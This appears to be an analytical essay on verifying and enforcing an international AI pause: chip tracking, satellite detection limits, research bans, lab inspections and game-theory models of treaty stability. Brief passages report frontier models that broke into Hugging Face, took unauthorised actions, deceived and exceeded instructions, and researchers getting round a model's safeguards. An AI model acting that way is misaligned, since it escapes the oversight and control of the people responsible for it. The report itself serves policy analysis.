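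The owner of a chip may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a register of owners would need to be paired with a register of customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States already needs to require suppliers to know who their customers are, so that it can learn how people get around its existing policies.

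Satellite images provide a check that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside are drawing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip data to estimate the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

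To convert a site's megawatts into computing power, an analyst has to know which chips it uses. Huawei's site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's whole fleet, which draws 1.9 gigawatts for some 1.7 million H100-equivalents, uses about 1.1 kilowatts for each. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Images of a site's roof also don't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

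Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws a large, nearly constant load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors also need the local utility's help to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power.

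Even small errors in accounting for AI chips matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors accounted for 99% of this, more than 150,000 H100-equivalents would still be unaccounted for.

### The smallest site that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants governments to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under inspectors' control. Inspectors therefore have to keep new chips from reaching owners outside their control, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and prevent forbidden work on the chips they already monitor.

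To see how well existing plans deal with each problem, the authors sorted the measures in eight published proposals. They then described a sufficient solution to each problem and asked whether it would still work at sites with the computing power of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s. They call the size at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. Most of the proposals concentrate on chips already under control, and two contain no measures for finding hidden sites. One of these two is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), an earlier plan for a "Compute Pause Button".

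Preventing forbidden work at a known site remains possible as the limit falls, because inspectors monitor every chip there. They can combine visits with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and security features built into the chips. They can also rerun part of a declared job to check that it gives the declared result. If doubts remain, they can switch the machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this last resort as reliable, but it would be expensive under a pause that is meant to leave existing models in use. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, which would have meant some 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. If 1% of that compute did forbidden work, it would equal a cluster of nearly 9,000 H100s, so inspectors would need to distinguish forbidden work from serving customers quite precisely.

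Controlling new chips should also remain possible for some years. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training, a secret factory would be easier to build, but it would still be larger and easier to notice than the data centres it supplied.

The search for undeclared chips is the first check to fail, because smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or supermarket,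 and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The best direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Smaller data centres are also far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit a thousand buildings in a year or two, but they could hardly visit 30,000 as well as all the cold stores and telephone exchanges that use power in the same way.

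From this, the authors conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Inspectors might catch a company that had neglected to register a site of 10,000, but a government breaking a treaty would presumably take precautions, so a negotiator who fears that case should plan around a figure closer to 100,000.

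More efficient chips also raise the figure, because the heat visible from outside depends on how much power a site uses. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same 10 megawatts would run almost 20,000 H100-equivalents on chips two years newer. It would run fewer than 5,000 on the chips Huawei uses in Inner Mongolia.

### What 10,000 chips could do

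A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would hold only about 1/1,500 of the 15 million reported worldwide in January. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock has grown at that rate since January, it would now be close to 40 million, or 4,000 times the size of such a site. Epoch AI estimated that the largest single data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, enough for 110 such sites. By the median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill 66.

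Whether a site that small is dangerous depends on what it can train. The time a training run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

Developers might achieve 40% of an H100's peak speed in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to repeat Grok 4's training run. A developer would need about 79,000 H100s to finish in six months. Inspectors would have a good chance of spotting a site of that size if its owner took no precautions, but with precautions the site would fall within the range where Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility.

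Strict legal limits look much harder to police by satellite. A site of 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days and PauseAI's limit of 10^25 in a month. Two of the eight proposals put the prohibition at 10^27, which the same site would take eight years to reach. The draft treaty therefore relies on records, informants and inspections, rather than satellites, to expose owners who refuse to register their clusters.

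However, a strict limit gives inspectors more time to catch cheaters, which this comparison leaves out. Dozens of existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so a cheater who slightly exceeds the cap breaks the treaty without endangering anyone. The cheater would still need hundreds of times as much computation to match Grok 4, and inspectors could notice the violation in the meantime. If the limit were just below the dangerous level, the first violation they missed could produce a dangerous model.

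### Research on a handful of chips

A ban on research is harder to check than a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed around half of the new methods in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. A cluster of eight H100s is less than a thousandth the size of one that a satellite might reveal. Scher, who led the writing of the draft treaty, knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

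However, developers report that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Someone trying to advance the frontier in secret would therefore eventually need more machines, money and colleagues, all of which leave traces.

Scher lists 28 ways to look for such traces or to keep the research from happening, and sorts them by target.

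| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could do forbidden research | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, review before publication |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, checks on what users ask models to do, lists of approved models |
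| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Limits on building or sharing AI that can do AI research, protection of algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful ways to detect secret projects. Both are familiar methods that governments could start using immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives people who report fraud between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

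The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. A pause treaty could likewise give inspectors strong legal rights that go unused because no government is willing to accuse another.

Inspectors could stay permanently at declared organisations, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher prefers automated checks where they are possible. A program could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, without showing the rest to a foreign inspector. Somebody would have to prove that the program had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Testing finished models for unexplained improvement could also warn of violations, but ability is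 as hard to measure here as it is for a capability ceiling.

Reviewing the code of every large training run on declared chips is a particularly good check on small secret laboratories. A group might discover a better training method on a few unregistered machines. To get the full benefit, it would want to use the method on a large cluster, and under a treaty inspectors would monitor nearly all of those. If they found an undeclared method in the code, they would have evidence of the secret research. This check cannot stop the research, but it limits use of the results to chips hidden from inspectors.

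Making the research illegal would also discourage it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Most AI researchers have other ways to earn a living, and investors would not fund illegal research if they could not sell the results.

Much of this depends on people, who can change their minds, talk to friends or accept a reward. AI systems that can do research themselves would remove that weakness from a secret project. Scher points out that a project needs both experts and chips until such systems exist, and only chips afterwards. Inspectors at declared sites could partly make up for this by watching AI systems far more closely than the law would let them watch human employees. But a hidden data centre with a capable model and a staff of trusted technicians would be very unlikely to produce an informant. Scher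 therefore considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten do for a limit on compute.

Several of the measures could be abused. A government that may search researchers' homes and monitor their devices to enforce a treaty can use the same powers against its critics. Scher acknowledges the risks of political repression and damage to lawful research. These risks are much smaller with whistleblower programmes, which is another reason to start with them.

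### Foreign inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors could verify a slowdown without new technology. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's leading AI companies and data centres. They would question employees, examine equipment and have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants companies to admit, many of these inspectors would work for a rival government. Some sceptics believe that a verified slowdown has to wait for new technology. They expect governments to refuse inspections that expose trade secrets, and the devices that could check a chip's work without revealing it are not yet secure against a hostile state.

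The proposal relies on records that already exist. AI companies log their experiments and the jobs that run on their chips, and according to AI Frontiers most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision, or check post-training data to see which abilities a company is trying to improve. Unlike a simple cap on FLOP, these checks could let a government permit training that makes a model safer or better at medicine while forbidding training that makes it better at AI research.

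For known laboratories, the claim that no new technology is needed is largely right. A large training run occupies thousands of machines for weeks and involves many employees, so it would be very hard to hide from someone who can read all their messages. To handle the volume of material, AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors search it with the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. If the reason for the slowdown is that AI systems may be unreliable or deceptive, inspectors have reason to distrust the company's own agents. Human inspectors could check samples of the agents' work and concentrate on the largest computing jobs.

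Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. AI Frontiers argues that official access would make little difference because these companies' secrets already leak when employees change jobs or publish research, and foreign governments can recruit insiders or break into networks. That may be true of the companies' present security, but an inspector would have the right to read everything, while spies get fragments, slowly and at some risk. The country with the better methods would also lose more from the exchange.

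The leaks could weaken the agreement itself. Inspectors who read a laboratory's code would learn its most efficient training methods, and their governments could use them at a hidden site. A method that halves the compute needed for a dangerous model also halves the size of the site that inspectors have to find. Scher recommends keeping today's algorithms secret to prevent this, but warns that they are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. Rules against copying files would stop an inspector from removing a model but not from remembering an idea. Automated review would reveal less, but the plan would again depend on technology that both governments do not yet trust.

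AI Frontiers compares AI inspections with the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads for more than two decades. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but AI inspectors would have to understand the work to judge it, so a government would reveal more to them.

The proposal is weaker at detecting undeclared sites. It would compare the chip makers' sales with the compute at declared laboratories, then use satellite images and electricity records as a precaution. These are the right methods and they already exist, but they can miss smuggled chips and small sites. Whole-lab inspection could begin soon and would make it very difficult for the known companies to cheat, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it elsewhere.

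### How long the checks would work

The smallest site that inspectors can find changes little from year to year, but the smallest site that matters keeps shrinking. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third of the previous year's level, and a training run again takes six months at 40% of peak speed, training a model as capable as Grok 4 would require the following.

| Years from now | FLOP needed to match Grok 4 | H100-equivalents needed |
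|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 980 |

The requirement drops below 10,000 in a little under two years. But a model like Grok 4 is already in use, and a pause aims to prevent more capable ones. If the danger began at ten times the compute, inspectors would have about four years by the same calculation, or less than two if concealment also raised the smallest detectable site to 100,000.

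A research ban is meant to slow this decline. If it cut research effort by 90% and progress slowed in proportion, two years would become almost twenty. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies hold unpublished methods that a secret project could steal or already have, and AI systems may replace some of the missing researchers. Even partial success would be valuable, because halving the rate of improvement doubles the time before a dangerous run can fit in a hidden site.

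Distributed training, or training one model on computers in several separate places, could have a similar effect more suddenly. Searching for a large site makes sense only if a dangerous run needs one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty, found this weakness in its own text. The draft barred owners from linking unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents for a joint run, but inspectors who found one such cluster could not easily tell that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI had assumed that ordinary internet connections would be too slow for such a run.

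MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments and simulates larger runs. The results led MIRI to tighten the definition of a cluster that must be registered, so that it would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and makes it use five times as many sites. The organisers would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to set up and maintain the equipment. Any technician might inform on the project, and a single surprise inspection could turn up evidence of the other sites. MIRI thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

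This is persuasive for a run of today's size, though the simulation extrapolates to networks larger than anyone has tried. The protection comes from the number of sites and people a run needs, which better algorithms also reduce. If a run needed 30,000 sites now, achieving the same result in three years would take about 1,100, and a capable intelligence service might be able to staff those with people it trusts.

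The draft treaty's research ban could cover distributed training, but companies have lawful reasons to improve the technique before any ban takes effect. Epoch AI expects that training runs may soon stop getting longer, and developers could respond by spreading each run over more clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten say that training methods that work over slow connections could make consumer graphics cards useful for large runs. Their own analysis and most plans for tracking hardware cover only specialised AI chips.

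On these figures, Finke's proposed five-year agreement could outlast the inspectors' ability to enforce it, unless the agreement also slowed research. Negotiators could shorten the term, or require the parties to review the limits once the compute needed for a dangerous run came close to what a hidden site could supply.

They could also begin counting chips before anyone agrees to a pause. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement starts. Until tracking begins, the stock they would have to search for keeps growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, enough for 200 sites that satellites could barely detect.

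## Keeping companies and countries in agreement

Inspectors can report cheating, but companies and governments will keep to a pause only if they expect to be better off taking part than staying out. A party that stops alone is in the weakest position because it makes the whole sacrifice, while its rivals share any gain in safety and can use the time to catch up.

### The incentive to race

The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example with two countries, one of which leads in AI. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

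| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each expects half the control, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the one that pauses gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both advance, each again expects half the control and gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

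The leader and the follower each gain by advancing, no matter what the other does. So both race and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5 each.

This depends on how dangerous the governments think it is to advance alone. With the other values unchanged, a country does worse by advancing alone than by joining a pause once the chance that advancing alone causes a catastrophe exceeds 34%. Each country would then prefer to pause if it were sure that the other would, and would race only out of fear that the other would not pause. Treaty campaigners tend to think that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it, while many of their opponents think the winner will dominate everyone else. They therefore disagree partly about whether a government would do better by advancing alone or by joining a pause. Convincing evidence of danger could make an agreement easier to keep, even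 if inspectors got no better at detecting cheating.

Companies face a choice similar to the one countries face, but a government can order all the companies in its territory to stop at the same time. No one can give such an order to both the United States and China.

### What happened when developers stopped in 2026

The first big interruption of 2026 was involuntary. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real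 time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government imposed the controls after a report that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. It let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the controls took little away from attackers, who could have used those models instead.

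OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June but limited access to about 20 approved organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week. Bove (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's return restored the market to where it had been before the order.

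OpenAI's interruption was voluntary and affected training. After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when the company published *Path to Astra* (2026).

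Some of the burden continued after training resumed. OpenAI now monitors its stronger models during all reinforcement learning that involves tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the activity.

OpenAI also slowed the development and release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 7 August because early tests suggested that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. The first customers got access to Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the slowdown began.

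Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. By the start of September it had paused some training too, but it did so after its own models took unauthorised actions, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's example had any influence.

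On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). Anthropic delayed its next training run in the same month.

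These cases show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain a leader. They are much weaker evidence about a pause of a year or more, because all of them were short and the companies had reasons to stop that did not depend on their rivals. Anthropic had to obey an order, and OpenAI could expect to lose customers' trust if a model deceived them or attacked someone else's computers.

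### How quickly a rival catches up

Gan's model estimates how long a leading country could pause AI development before losing its lead. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed takes 18 months to go through this period, and the follower begins six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning methods that the leader has already developed. In a simplified version of the model,

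follower's speed = a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. While the gap is wide, there is a lot to copy and the follower moves quickly. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion fades, until the follower has to rely on its own research for the last stretch. The time it takes to draw level, called the catch-up time, is

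T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a),

where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts. Suppose that the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, with about four-fifths of its progress coming from diffusion. It then needs 12 months to catch up. If it made all its progress through its own research, it would need only six.

Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and worked out what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion. The calculation therefore doesn't show that China, or any other real follower, would take a year. Nobody has measured the share directly. If the follower were four months behind and still needed 12 months to catch up, the share would be 94%, and if it were eight months behind, 58%.

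A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In the example, it can stay ahead indefinitely by spending less than 1% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead shrinks until it would have almost no time to respond to a surprise. Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead is therefore roughly right for a long halt, but a leader that keeps going at a slower pace runs out of time to respond before it loses its lead.

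### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower could still break out by secretly resuming development. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader discovers the breakout within that window, it can restart before the follower passes it.

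The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out after two years has 16 times as much compute as at the start, but its research is only four times as fast because compute has diminishing returns in the model. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six, even though neither country has built a better AI model. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

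Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to make cheating a bad bet. A country that keeps the agreement gets 2.5. If it cheats and its rival finds out in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0. If nobody finds out in time, it gets 3.2. With p as the chance of a timely discovery, cheating does not pay when

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to make discoveries more often to keep p at that level. More frequent discoveries cost more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race.

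| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Average wait for a discovery that deters cheating, in months | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0 and requires no monitoring, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections. They start to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. At that point only 4.2 months of the example's three-year pause remain, less time than a cheat would need to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible from the start. A country that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the standard agreement only through month 10.9.

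A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to discourage a government that weighs its expected gains, but it would do little to reassure an anxious rival, because a determined cheat would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. To reduce that to 10%, the two countries would need six times as many discoveries, and at Gan's prices each would have to pay about 5.2 at the start of the pause to gain 1.5. A government that regards a successful breakout as a threat to its existence would probably want a risk closer to 10%, and would then need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

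### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Reasonable changes to the inputs change the date substantially. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last through month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the standard cost of monitoring the two countries could never reach an agreement. Adding matched safety research, with verification that both countries do it, would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

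The catastrophe risks in the payoff table are also much lower than those in the scenario used in the rest of the model, where a leader that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's risks in the game, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would do better to let a cheat go ahead than to resume its own programme. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, so monitoring can't deter cheating. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the countries have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement lasts only a few days.

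The payoff table also assumes that a follower gains an advantage as soon as it passes the level at which the leader stopped. But in Gan's own simulation, the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule, because it does research much faster. Cheating therefore gains the follower little if all that matters is who reaches that milestone first, but the game is a good model of the danger if a temporary lead would let the follower disable the leader's computers or weapons.

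The least speculative result is that the time to respond to cheating gets shorter if chips accumulate while models do not advance. Limiting the growth of compute slows this loss of time.

### When restraint at home raises the danger

Gan also simulated what happens when the leader adopts safety measures and the follower keeps racing. In these simulations the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends once either country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because the winner can then stop or defend against the other's AI. The second assumes that each country's programme stays dangerous until it is finished.

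| What the leader does | Catastrophe risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Makes its researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

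A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no rival, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when there is one. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are powerful and each month is dangerous. The follower then catches up with weaker safety, and two very dangerous programmes run side by side for longer. An early pause works better because the models are still less capable and the leader can use what it learns about safety later.

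Making researchers use older models resembles the legal waiting period that Amodei has proposed for new models. Gan's figures are a reason for legislators to consider when a limit takes effect as well as how strict it is. They do not show that a waiting period would raise the risk, because its effect depends on how long the wait is and how fast the rival moves. In the second column, where winning the race does not make the other country's AI safe, almost nothing the leader does alone reduces the danger much.

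### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project has proposed such an agreement, called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and opens its research to the other, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters.

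Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about three and a half months at the end of year three and just over one month at the end of year five. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the two countries would stop being willing to pay for it early in the fourth year.

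But compute doesn't have to grow that fast under a treaty. If it doubled every two years, research capacity would grow as much in five years as it does in the first 15 months of Gan's example. With the other values unchanged, the agreement could then last the full term. Plan A also leaves six years between the agreement and the pause. In that time, inspectors could start tracking chips, and each government could find out whether the other lets the inspectors work.

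Starting the pause late leaves governments less time to respond to cheating. Gan's example freezes AI near the beginning of the model's scale, whereas Plan A would freeze it near the end, where the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast. Anyone who broke the pause with AI as capable as the best human experts could make a great deal of progress in a few weeks. A five-year pause at that level therefore needs tight control of chips and of how existing models are used, and governments would have to be able to respond to a breach within weeks.

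### Lessons from arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons although neither trusted the other. An American assessment of the START treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished collecting information from judging whether cheating mattered and preparing countermeasures in time. A few hidden warheads would have made little difference between countries that each had thousands, so negotiators could accept imperfect inspections. The same approach suits AI as long as small breaches stay small, but it becomes riskier if a secret project can use its first gains to speed up the next ones.

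The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the closest precedent for the response window. Its negotiators worked from breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They extended it from two or three months to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Under an AI treaty, governments could similarly decide how much warning they needed, then limit models and chips so that a rush to build dangerous AI would take longer than that. If a better training method leaked, they would have to tighten the limits to keep the same warning time. But AI helps to build better AI, so its breakout time would be harder to estimate than uranium's and could fall suddenly.

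International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear agreement, yet the United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of government. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb eventually shrank to weeks. Good monitoring was not enough to preserve the agreement when a new government opposed it, and a five-year AI pause would have to last through at least one American presidential election.

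The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how to make staying outside an agreement unattractive. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and richer members paid poorer ones to change their production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could likewise reserve the best chips for members and give countries that stop building frontier models a share of the benefits from existing ones. The protocol also had a means of detection that no government controlled. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that someone was producing a banned gas. Researchers later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

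AI lacks some of these advantages. Industry could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals at an acceptable cost, but nobody has a substitute for more capable AI. A company that violated the chemical ban gained a little money and no military power. Air monitoring also can't detect a training run.

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

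AI research shares some of the features that made this possible. Much of the work is the same whether its purpose is lawful or forbidden, and small laboratories are hard to find. The Soviet programme also weakens the hope that any large conspiracy will produce an informant, since the first senior scientist to defect from Biopreparat did so in 1989, some 15 years after it was founded. A government that controls its people's travel and communications can keep a very large secret for longer than any of the response windows in Gan's example. But the convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious site, and frontier AI needs far more conspicuous equipment than growing bacteria does.

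### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government supports a pause. In July 2025 the White House published a national AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. China presents itself as a supporter of international rules, and that same month it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. But it wants these rules to help countries develop AI, and it has not offered to stop its own companies.

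Critics in China have called pacing a Cold War tactic. Amodei would have democracies settle the limits before they approach China, which can look from Beijing like a request to accept second place permanently. A joint pause preserves the existing gap, and in Gan's game the follower has less reason to cooperate if it already expects the smaller share of control. The agreement holds through month 18.9 when the leader's share is 50%, through month 10.8 at 55%, and through month 2.9 at 60%.

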